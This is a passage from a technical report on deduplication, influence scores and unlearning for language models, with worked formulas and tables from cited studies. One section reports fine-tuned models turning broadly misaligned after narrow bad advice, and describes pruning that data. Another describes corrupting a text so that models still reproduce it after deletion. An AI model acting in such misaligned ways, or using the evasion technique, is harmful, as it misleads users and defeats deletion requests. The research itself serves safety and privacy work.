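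Embeddings also match documents that are not duplicates. GPT-4o rejected 37.5% of the matches with a similarity of 0.99 or more out of 1. Technical documents are especially likely to be wrongly matched because they share so much vocabulary. The CuraWeb team therefore removes a document only after adding up evidence from several close matches, which reduced the false positives in that range to 28%. A stricter threshold would keep more documents that are distinct, but also more paraphrases. All of Reflection's deduplication steps compare wording, so most paraphrases remain in Beam's web data.

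### Why paraphrases may act as copies in larger models

Whether a paraphrase counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 deduplicated educational web pages and made six altered versions of each: one with 5% of the characters replaced, one with 5% of the words deleted, one with every other letter capitalised, and translations into Chinese, French and German. For each original and altered page, they computed the training gradient, which gives the direction in which the text would move the model's parameters. They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each original and its altered versions, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

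In weaker models, several kinds of altered text had gradients no more similar to those of their originals than unrelated English pages did. The gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, altered texts were consistently more similar to their originals than unrelated pages were. This gap widened during training, and larger models reached a given gap in fewer steps. A German translation may therefore be a largely new training signal for a small model but closer to a repeat for a large one.

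Larger models also train on more documents, so each document is more likely to have a close match. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from the same deduplicated collection, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and found each document's nearest neighbour. Even when documents are unrelated, neighbours get closer as a sample grows because more points share the same space. For N points spread evenly in d dimensions, the average gap (1 minus the cosine similarity) should shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d). The gaps followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents, but shrank much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, the gaps departed from the power law at a sample size about ten times smaller.

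Not all of these close neighbours are duplicates. The CuraWeb team used the same embedding model as Kazdan and colleagues, and more than a third of its closest matches were false. The departure from the power law is therefore good evidence that documents cluster together at scale, but weaker evidence of how many are duplicates.

### A design effect that depends on the model

Kazdan and colleagues use these ideas to derive an effective sample size. Suppose that there are K equally common meanings, that each document expresses one of them, and that training draws n documents at random. Write a document's gradient as

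g = μ + δ_z + ξ,

where μ is the average over all documents, δ_z is the part common to every text with meaning z, and ξ is the part that comes from the particular wording. Then let ρ be the share of the variation in gradients that is due to meaning:

ρ = E‖δ_z‖² / E‖g − μ‖².

This is an intraclass correlation in which the clusters are meanings and the measurement is the gradient. The variance of the average of n gradients then follows from counting pairs, as for any design effect. Each document paired with itself contributes σ², the variance of a single gradient. Each of the n(n − 1) other ordered pairs has a 1/K chance of sharing a meaning, in which case it contributes ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

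(1/n²) · (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²/K) = (σ²/n) · (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

Independent documents would give σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

The denominator is the usual design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, except that (n − 1)/K replaces m − 1. Both count the other documents in a document's cluster, and here the number is an average because the draws are random. But here ρ also depends on the model, so the same corpus can have a different effective size for each model that trains on it. With K = 100,000 meanings, the formula gives these effective sample sizes:

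| Documents (n) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 333,000 | about 111,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 400,000 | about 118,000 |
| 10,000,000 | about 476,000 | about 123,000 |
| Limit (K/ρ) | 500,000 | 125,000 |

The second million documents adds about 67,000 effective documents for the model with ρ = 0.2, but only about 6,500 for the one with ρ = 0.8.

Real meanings are not equally common. If meaning z makes up a fraction w_z of the corpus, K becomes 1/Σw_z², and large clusters dominate the sum. Suppose each of the 360 million documents in C4 had its own meaning, except for those in the cluster of 250,933 documents. K would be about 2 million, but removing that one cluster would raise it to almost 360 million. K is therefore a poor summary of a corpus that still contains a few very large clusters.

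A developer can estimate K from the fraction q of documents in a random sample of N that have the same meaning as at least one other document in the sample. K is about (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q)), so if 10% of a million documents have a match, K is about 9.5 million. Kazdan and colleagues infer q from the average similarity of nearest neighbours. To do this for paraphrases, a developer needs to know how similar the embeddings of true duplicates are, which the developer could estimate from translations.

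### What the training experiments leave open

Kazdan and colleagues tested how repetition affects training by training models on documents drawn, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models did about as well with a small pool as with practically unlimited data. In larger models, a small pool raised the loss, and the increase grew rapidly with model size. A formula with three fitted constants predicted the losses with an average error of 0.77%, or 0.90% when it used K estimated from nearest neighbours.

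But the largest model had only 344 million parameters. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to treat paraphrases as duplicates, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. By their own assumptions, two identical texts have a correlation of 1 in every model, so the experiment couldn't test whether ρ rises with model size. The larger models also trained on more documents, so they went through the same pool more times. The gradient comparison remains the main evidence that ρ rises. The formula describes the average gradient at one moment in training, which is quite different from what the finished model has learned.

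Research on memorisation also suggests that wording matters more than meaning. Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase added only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorisation of the original as an exact copy did. The paraphrases that kept the most four-token runs from the original added the most. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random added more than any paraphrase (0.43 times as much as an exact copy), even though the replacements badly distort the meaning.

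The two findings are compatible, because a model can learn the same fact from two texts without memorising the wording of either. Shilov and colleagues also studied small, already pretrained models, and they caution that larger models trained from scratch may differ. A developer who promises that a model won't reproduce someone's text can therefore rely on clusters of texts that share wording, but removing a fact requires clusters of semantic duplicates, which deduplication finds much less reliably.

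### Shared sites and authors

Even perfect removal of paraphrases would leave pages that share a website or an author. These pages may be only weakly related, but weak correlations add up in large clusters. If pages from the same site had a correlation of 0.01 on some measure, and each site contributed 10,000 pages, the design effect would be about 101 even with no duplicates. None of these studies reports how many pages the largest sites or authors contribute to a deduplicated corpus, so the real design effect could be much smaller or larger. Developers could at least use web addresses to count the pages from each site.

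Deduplication also creates a little dependence. If a developer draws pages independently and discards repeats, the presence of one page means that its copies are absent. The effect on averages is negligible in a corpus of billions of pages, but it can matter for a single page. Someone may ask a developer to delete a copy that deduplication already discarded, while a copy from another site stays in the training data.

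### How to settle the question

A developer could test independence directly by measuring the design effect in a deduplicated corpus. They would group the documents by meaning, by site and, where possible, by author, then divide the cluster-robust variance of the average loss or influence score under each grouping by the ordinary variance. If this ratio, the design effect, stayed near 1 for every grouping and for models of increasing size, the developer could reasonably treat the documents as independent when averaging those quantities. A design effect of 50 when grouping by site, for example, would mean that error bars calculated as if documents were independent are about seven times too narrow.

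Finding out what models learn from paraphrases would take a training experiment. Researchers could train models of several sizes, up to many billions of parameters, on two corpora with the same number of documents. Every document in the first would have a distinct meaning, while the second would have a tenth as many meanings, each expressed in ten paraphrases. If ρ rises with capability as Kazdan and colleagues expect, the disadvantage of the second corpus should grow with model size, and by more than it does when documents only have more paraphrases. Keeping the number of documents the same across model sizes would separate the two explanations, which the existing runs could not do.

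## What an influence score means for a document with near-copies

Deduplication leaves many near-duplicates and most paraphrases in web data, so many of the documents a developer scores for influence will have near-copies. The effect on the scores is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand.

### Five copies of one observation

Suppose the training data consists of m identical observations, each with the value 1, and the model is a single number θ. Training minimises

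½ · m(1 − θ)² + ½ · λθ².

The first term is small when θ is close to the data. The second, a ridge penalty of strength λ, pulls θ back towards 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives m(1 − θ) = λθ, so the estimate is

θ̂ = m / (m + λ).

With five copies and λ = 1, the estimate is 5/6, or 0.833. Removing one copy lowers it to 4/5, so the leave-one-out effect is 0.033. Removing all five lowers it to 0, so the group effect is 0.833, 25 times the leave-one-out effect.

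The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect by dividing a copy's gradient by the curvature of the training objective. The gradient has size 1 − θ̂ = 1/6 and the curvature is m + λ = 6, which gives 1/36, or 0.028, a fair estimate of the actual 0.033. But adding up the estimates for all five copies gives 0.139, which underestimates the effect of removing them all by a factor of (m + λ)/λ = 6. This is because each estimate divides by 6, although only the penalty's curvature of 1 remains once all the copies are gone.

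Another popular score is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the change it makes when it is added to the training data, averaged over every order in which the documents could be added, starting from none. Here the first copy added raises the estimate by 0.5, and the next four raise it by 0.167, 0.083, 0.05 and 0.033. Each copy is equally likely to be in any of these five positions, so each has a Shapley value of 0.167, the average of the five increases. The leave-one-out effect is only the last increase, 0.033.

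Each of these numbers except the sum of 0.139 is the correct answer to some question. The effect of deleting one web page is 0.033, while 0.833 measures how much the page's content contributed to the model. The Shapley value of 0.167 is a fair share of the credit, which is useful for paying the owners of the copies but doesn't predict the effect of any planned deletion. The five shares add up to the group effect here only because the training set contains nothing else.

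More copies make the gap wider (again with λ = 1):

| Copies | Effect of removing all | Effect of removing one | Sum of influence estimates | Shapley value of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.0024 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |

As copies accumulate, the content matters more, but every score for a single copy shrinks towards zero. Even the summed estimate for the whole cluster shrinks.

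Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version for linear regression. Removing all c copies of an observation has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one, where h is the observation's leverage, a measure of how strongly it pulls the model's prediction towards itself. In the example h is 1/6, and the formula gives 25. The ratio always exceeds c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c.

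Leverage depends on the rest of the data. If the training set also contained 95 other observations of the same quantity, whatever their values, the summed estimates for the five copies would be too low by a factor of only 101/96, or about 1.05. The underestimate is therefore largest for content that little else in the training data is relevant to. Specialised dangerous knowledge probably fits that description better than most text does, because it may appear only in a few copied documents.

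### Near-duplicates lower self-influence but increase copying

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found a similar pattern in a language model. Their data contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer pairs and five versions of each of another 100 pairs, one with the true answer and four with a single random token of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo 1,000 times, tossing a coin for each of the 1,500 records to decide whether to include it in that run.

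From these runs they could measure the influence of any record on any target record. This influence is the average loss on the target in models trained without the record, minus the average loss in models trained with it. When the record and the target are the same, it is called self-influence. They also gave the models each question and compared the answers with the true ones using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1.

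| Average for each record | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU overlap with the true answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced answers with near-duplicates far more closely than other answers, although the overlap varied a great deal from record to record. Someone who relied on self-influence would instead conclude that the models had memorised these records only about a third as strongly as the others. Self-influence is low because, when a coin toss excludes one version of an answer, at least one of the other four is still in the training data in 15 out of 16 runs on average. The models on both sides of the comparison have therefore usually seen almost the same text. Similarly, in the ridge example, one copy's effect is 0.119 when averaged over random halves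 of the other copies, compared with 0.5 for an observation that has no copies.

This would make a fixed cut-off fail in practice. Suppose a developer flags every record with a self-influence above 1 as a memorisation risk. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with the standard deviations that Meeus and colleagues report, the developer would flag about 92% of the unique records and almost none of those with near-duplicates, even though the model is most likely to repeat the latter.

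The last row of the table offers a way to detect the problem. A unique record influences the model's prediction of it far more than any other record does. When a record has near-duplicates, their influence is almost as large as its own, so the ratio of the two is close to 1. Meeus and colleagues also computed this ratio for 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, again with 1,000 trained models. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image had an influence on it of 0.6681. The two images were near-duplicates, and the five images with the next-lowest ratios also had near-duplicates.

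These near-duplicates were already in the collection, so the method isn't limited to planted copies. But it took 1,000 training runs on small datasets, and the planted text differed from the original by only one token. These results don't show whether an approximation of influence that takes less compute would reveal paraphrases in a web corpus.

### Adding up scores over a group

The best evidence for adding up influence scores comes from Koh and colleagues. They built 1,700 groups of training points from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They made many of the groups coherent, for example by choosing points with similar features or gradients, because they expected summed scores to be less accurate for such groups. They then retrained a logistic regression model without each group and compared the actual effect with the summed influence.

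The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, so groups with larger predicted effects nearly always had larger actual effects. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. Summed influence tended to be too small, except for groups whose predicted effect was to reduce the test loss. Results were mixed for groups that arose naturally. When each group was everything one crowdworker had written for the MultiNLI dataset, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, where each group was the examples one automatic rule had labelled, the ranking was essentially perfect.

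This helps a developer choose which of fifty sources to investigate first, but it's less helpful for judging whether removing the top source will be enough, since the actual effect could be several times the predicted one.

Koh and colleagues also prove that, for copies of a single point, summed influence is too small by a factor of at most 1 + σ/λ, apart from higher-order errors, where σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In the ridge example σ is 5 and λ is 1, so the bound equals the factor of 6 found above. They use two synthetic counterexamples to show that the high correlations aren't guaranteed. In the first, summed influence for some groups has the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate that uses the curvature remaining after the group is removed. In the second, every group consists of copies of one point, and summed influence is always too small, but by a factor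 that varies so much between groups that a low score no longer implies a small effect.

The table of ridge results contains such a reversal. Suppose two separate parameters each follow the ridge model, one resting on a single observation and the other on 100 copies. The single observation has a summed score of 0.25 and a group effect of 0.5, while the copies have a summed score of 0.0098 and a group effect of 0.99. A developer who sorted by score would therefore rank the single observation above the copies, even though the copies have the larger effect. The groups that Koh and colleagues tested on real data did not consist of exact copies, and the number of copies on the web ranges from two to hundreds of thousands. Their correlations therefore offer some reassurance about groups based on author or topic, but little evidence about clusters of duplicates.

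Adding up individual scores can also overstate a group's effect. Hu and colleagues describe cancellation, in which removing the two highest-scoring points together changes a prediction less than removing one of them. They show that this can happen in ordinary linear regression even when every individual score is exact.

The evidence for neural networks is weaker. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds a correction for interactions among a group's members. The correction matters little for one example, but it grows with the square of the group's share of the data. It raised the correlation between estimated effects and those measured by retraining by more than 55% in a logistic regression on handwritten digits with half the training data removed. For deep networks, neither the simple sum of individual influence scores nor the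 corrected version gave good estimates across different groups.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on a language model with 500 million parameters. It used the linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark that compares a method's predicted ranking of training subsets with the actual performance of models trained on them. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the best method that adds up gradient-based scores averaged 18.45 over four datasets, and the paper's own method averaged 26.23. The paper's method gives the members of a group unequal weights, but it also learns its representation of the text from thousands of earlier training runs, so the weighting may explain only part of the improvement.

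Benchmarks of this kind usually draw their subsets at random, which makes them poor tests of how a method handles duplicate clusters. A random half of the data leaves out all five copies of a text in only about one draw in 32. A method could therefore score well without predicting what happens when a whole cluster is removed.

### Recomputing scores after each removal

Statisticians use the term masking for cases where one observation hides the importance of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces a stepwise remedy to a 1980 textbook. The modern version that Hu and colleagues study removes the highest-scoring example, recomputes all the scores, and repeats. In the ridge example, the leave-one-out effect of each remaining copy rises from 0.033 to 0.05, 0.083, 0.167 and 0.5 as the other copies are removed. On real data, Hu and colleagues found that recomputing the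 scores identified sets with greater influence than a single ranking did, including for small neural networks.

However, the other copies' scores start to rise only after the procedure removes one copy. If all five start near the bottom of the ranking, the procedure may use all its allowed deletions on unique documents. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) treats it as possible for this kind of stepwise search to fail even in linear regression, where every deletion has an exact formula. A developer can avoid the problem by grouping known near-duplicates before scoring, then removing whole clusters at each step. Recomputing scores for a language model takes a lot of compute, so it would make sense to remove clusters in large batches.

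### How Shapley values divide credit among copies

Shapley values don't vanish as quickly as leave-one-out effects, but they reward copying, as researchers noticed when they designed markets for data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), sellers A and B own identical data, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If A lists a second copy, each of the three identical items has a value of one third, and A's total rises to two thirds even though the buyer has gained nothing. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a seller's total Shapley value keeps rising with the number of copies when copies add nothing new and data has diminishing returns. Leave-one-out effects don't reward copying in this way, and neither does the Banzhaf value, which averages a document's effect over random halves of the other data, much as Meeus and colleagues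 did.

A developer tracing harmful behaviour would use the scores to assign blame rather than credit. A site that republishes a dangerous page many times gets most of the blame, which may be reasonable if the aim is to find bad sources. But as copies are added, the original page and each copy get a smaller share. With a cut-off of 0.2 in the ridge example, the developer would flag a lone observation with a value of 0.5 and miss all five copies at 0.167. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposes a variant that protects the original creators by crediting later packagers only for what they add. Using it requires knowing who came first, which is often unclear on the web.

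Shapley values used to require retraining on many subsets of the data, and they were unstable when training was random. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by computing a Shapley value for each step of a single run and adding these up. At each step, a document's main contribution is the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the text that the developer wants to explain. A smaller second term measures how the document interacts with others in the same batch. This term divides credit among copies in the same batch but not among copies in different batches, though a later copy may score lower because the model has already learned from an earlier one.

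Wang and colleagues also tested whether influence scores can trace a paraphrase to its source. They took texts from the training data of a GPT-2 model and had GPT-4 rewrite them to different degrees. They then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their influence on each rewrite. A lower rank number for the original means it was scored as more influential.

| Relation to the original | In-run Shapley (second order) | Influence function | Word matching |
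|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Both influence methods ranked the original in the top 0.1% even for a new text that shared only its topic, a case in which word matching was useless. Influence scores can therefore find related documents that word matching misses. For paraphrases, though, word matching did as well or better, and it takes far less compute.

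The rewritten texts were used only as queries, not as training data, so the test shows that a developer can trace a suspicious output to a source that uses different words. It doesn't show how the scores would change if the paraphrases were also in the training data and could receive some of the credit given to the original.

### Random variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that this randomness explains many reports of influence functions failing to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect, which the differences between runs easily hide.

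Near-duplicates make noise between training runs a bigger problem because they shrink the leave-one-out effect. Suppose the ridge estimate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. To see the leave-one-out effect of 0.033 at twice its standard error, a developer would need 72 runs with the copy and 72 without it. The group effect of 0.833 would be obvious from one run with the whole group and one without it. Measuring the cluster therefore takes fewer runs and is more informative, as long as the developer can find its members.

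Averages can also hide a document's effects. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a document could have little effect on the average rate of some misbehaviour but make a very bad run more likely, and the influence scores that developers normally use would not reveal this.

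### Pruning the data behind emergent misalignment

Two 2026 studies used attribution to prune the data behind emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad material causes broad bad behaviour. Both checked their rankings by retraining, which makes them unusually good tests.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* mainly used OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. A second model judged its answers to 44 unrelated questions. Fewer than 5% of the answers were misaligned before fine-tuning, compared with about 45% after training on the career advice. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 combinations of random seeds and data orders for each condition. Removing examples at random barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about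 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The ranking is therefore informative, and not only at the extremes. When the researchers split the data into tenths by score and trained on each separately, the higher-scoring tenths generally produced more misalignment. A classifier that rated how harmful each example was did worse than the ranking at choosing what to remove from this dataset.

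As a safety measure, however, a drop from 45% to 40% is small, and redundancy is a likely reason. Training on even a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, reproduced the misalignment rate of the full dataset. Removing the most influential fifth left some 4,700 examples of bad advice, about 16 times as many as in that 5%. These examples aren't copies of one another, but many of them seem to be interchangeable in their effect on misalignment.

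The study also shows that examples with low influence scores can be harmful. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, but models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. One selection of 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for another. The weaker examples seem to dilute the stronger ones in the full dataset but cause misalignment on their own. An example's effect depends on the other examples in the training set, so a single score computed on the full dataset can't describe it fully.

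*Concept Influence* used datasets that were half harmless and half harmful. It measured each example's influence on an internal direction that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than on the wording of one answer. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reliably reduced the trait, while training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. The researchers also grouped examples by meaning, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Removing whole groups in order of influence also reduced the trait.

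The filtering was repeated on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5%, as ranked by a simple method that compares each example with the "evil" direction, gave a score of 0.8 with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. So most of the data was unnecessary for the skill the developers wanted, which makes aggressive pruning much more practical.

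Neither study settles how examples interact, and *Concept Influence* leaves a principled method for scoring groups to future work. It's also hard to predict how near-duplicates would affect these rankings. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths. In the ridge example, copies lower the influence estimate partly by shortening each copy's gradient, and ignoring length would remove that part of the effect. Duplicated examples might then stay high in the ranking, but their scores would no longer estimate the effect of removing one of them.

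A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers could take the 300 most influential examples of bad career advice, add four near-duplicates of each, recompute the scores and prune the top fifth again. If the duplicated examples fell in the ranking, pruning would remove weaker examples in their place, and the misalignment rate would stay higher than if the researchers removed whole clusters. They should repeat the test with paraphrases, which a developer is less likely to have found beforehand.

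### High scores and low scores

Influence scores work well for deciding which documents to inspect first. Retraining confirmed the rankings in both studies of emergent misalignment, and Koh and colleagues' results support ranking groups, at least in simple models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact, so a developer would still need to check them. The scores also depend on the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, scores from different random seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models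 were sometimes negatively correlated.

Influence scores also remain useful for finding clusters. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that highly influential examples often lie close together. The top of a ranking is therefore a good place to start searching for near-duplicates and paraphrases. When several documents have almost the same influence on one another, a developer has a reason to treat them as a cluster even if their wording differs.

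A low influence score does not prove that a document is harmless. The score can be low because the document has copies, because stronger examples outweigh it, or because the method missed it. Such misses are common. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. Results can also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between those based on gradients, internal states, embeddings and shared words.

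Adding up scores to predict the effect of a deletion is unreliable for similar reasons, and with copies the sum is likely to be far too small. To rule out a suspicious document as the cause of a behaviour, a developer has to find its relatives, retrain a model without any of them and measure the behaviour. This is practical for fine-tuning data, as the dozens of retrained models in the 2026 studies show. For pretraining data, a developer could do it only for a short list of clusters and probably only with a smaller model, which may not be influenced most by the same documents as the full-size one.

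## Does removing documents remove what a model learned from them?

Full retraining without a deleted record achieves exact unlearning, the strongest guarantee a developer can give about that record. But people who ask for a deletion usually also want the model to stop repeating a text or helping someone make a weapon, and whether retraining achieves this depends on what the remaining documents contain.

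### Deleting text and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, let it continue with the most likely token at each step, and listed the cases where it reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. They deleted every exact occurrence of the listed 50-token sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and tried the same prompts again.

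The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, and this share varied little with model size. A stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token window that shared a run of five tokens with a listed sequence, reduced the share to about 1%, but it also deleted 31% of the training data. Filtering on ten-token runs deleted 1.6% of the data, and filtering on exact matches deleted 0.05%.

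Neither figure applies directly to an ordinary deletion request. The strict filter removed so much data partly because it had to cover the whole list at once. The list's roughly 150,000 sequences contain up to seven million different five-token runs, many of them everyday phrases, so a developer removing one page would lose far less data. The 40% figure is also specific to memorised text. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so the list probably contained far more copied material than a random selection of pages would.

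### Templates and predictable text

To find out why the retrained models could still complete some deleted sequences, Liu and colleagues picked a few of those sequences at random and searched the original training data for passages that differed by fewer than 20 edits. They found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the sequences the models could still complete seem to come from templates. For example, one has questions about the origins and crest of the Irish McSweeney family, and another has the same questions about the English Ragsdale family. Both were on the deletion list, but the same website presumably has pages for many other surnames, which exact matching leaves in the training data. The prompt supplies the surname, so a model that has learned the template can fill in the rest.

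The five-token filter removes most text of this kind. The completions that survive are increasingly ones that a model can produce without having seen the text, such as a count in Roman numerals, and deleting more copies would not prevent these. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could also produce a growing share of the surviving completions. So could a new model trained on other parts of FineWeb-Edu. Liu and colleagues found no case where a model had recreated a deleted text by anything more creative than reconstructing it from similar passages or continuing a pattern.

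Someone can deliberately make a text much more likely to survive deletion than it would be by chance. In a second experiment, the researchers took texts too recent for existing models to have seen and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. When they fine-tuned models on versions with about half the tokens replaced by random ones, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the original word for word. Splitting a text into short overlapping chunks worked much less well. For most methods, larger models succeeded more often. A developer who searched for long runs of matching tokens would find none of the corrupted versions.

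### Whether the text had left the training data

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that texts with near-duplicates were in the training data all along. They choose a measure of distance d, such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance ε. A sequence s is then a member of the dataset D if

d(y, s) ≤ ε for some sequence y in D of the same length.

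When ε is 0, a text counts as a member of the training data only if an exact copy remains, but with a larger ε, a near-duplicate is enough. By this definition, a model that completes the McSweeney text has memorised it from near-duplicates, so the completion is not evidence that models can reproduce text they never trained on. For predictable text, Cooper and colleagues propose a conformal test that compares the model's performance on that text with its performance on text known to be outside the training data.

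The two groups largely agree about what happened, and Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that a collection of similar sequences could be the unit of membership. The groups differ on what counts as removal. If near-duplicates are members, deleting only exact matches is incomplete, and most of the 40% reflects that incomplete deletion rather than a weakness of retraining. The natural remedy is then to delete the near-duplicates too, as supporters of the cluster-level view recommend.

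The developer still has to choose a tolerance. In one experiment, Cooper and colleagues allowed five edits in 50 tokens, while Liu and colleagues searched for neighbours at up to four times that distance. A version with half its tokens replaced would usually fall outside both limits. Researchers use simple distances and small tolerances partly because it is hard to define similarity of meaning in a way that separates memorisation from generalisation, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge.

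Duplicates also make it harder to check whether a developer has honoured a deletion request. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, found that when data is duplicated, even a model retrained from scratch can fail a check on whether the deleted data still influences it. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the term "deletion floor" for the loss that exact retraining leaves on the deleted example. In the ridge model with five copies of an observation at 1, retraining without one copy gives an estimate of 0.8, an error of 0.2. The error was already 0.167 before the deletion, so removing the copy adds only 0.033. Retraining without all five copies raises the error to 1. A developer who correctly retrains without one copy will therefore fail a check that requires an error of at least 0.5.

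### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Deleting some people's data can also change what a model reveals about people who did not request deletion. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, each only once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every training address that appeared in its answers, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text. The new model stopped producing the deleted addresses but revealed others that the previous one had not. The same prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds, and different prompts might still have extracted some.

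Randomness in training can change which addresses a model reveals, so Borkar and colleagues also trained five new models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses had a similar effect. The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses relatively well, which suggests that they were close to being extractable from the start.

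Exact unlearning does not protect those other people, because it requires only a model trained without the deleted addresses. Differential privacy does limit the effect, because it also bounds how much the deletions can change the chance that the model reveals someone else's address, but this bound weakens as more addresses are deleted together.

The same study shows that later training can make earlier data extractable. Over 30 checkpoints and five training runs, Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address was not extractable just after the model trained on it but became so after the model trained on other text. When they removed text containing matching names from the later data and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of the addresses were extractable.

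This is good evidence that overlapping text matters, although some of the addresses would probably have disappeared after any change to the data. In a separate test on four addresses, the researchers replaced the later data with fresh text, and the address became extractable in only about 36% of trials. The 94% that disappeared should therefore be compared with a baseline of roughly 64%, though four addresses are too few to make that baseline precise. A simple classifier that relied mainly on the overlap between an address and the other training text adds some support. It identified 87% of the affected addresses, and 94% of those it picked were correct. The unaffected addresses used for comparison had the same first names, so a shared first name alone cannot explain the effect. Someone making a privacy request would be very unlikely to know whose details overlap with their own in this way.

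### Damage to related knowledge

Retraining a large language model for every removal request is too expensive, so developers usually alter the finished model. Many of these methods push the model towards failing on the unwanted material, even if a model retrained without it would still get some of it right. They can therefore remove too much, including related knowledge the model should have kept.

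Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, measured this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. They trained a model to recognise the broader categories, then tried to make it forget one of the five classes of fish. The table gives the model's accuracy on new images.

| Method | Aquarium fish (to forget) | Other fish | The other 95 classes |
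|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Further training on the retained images | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
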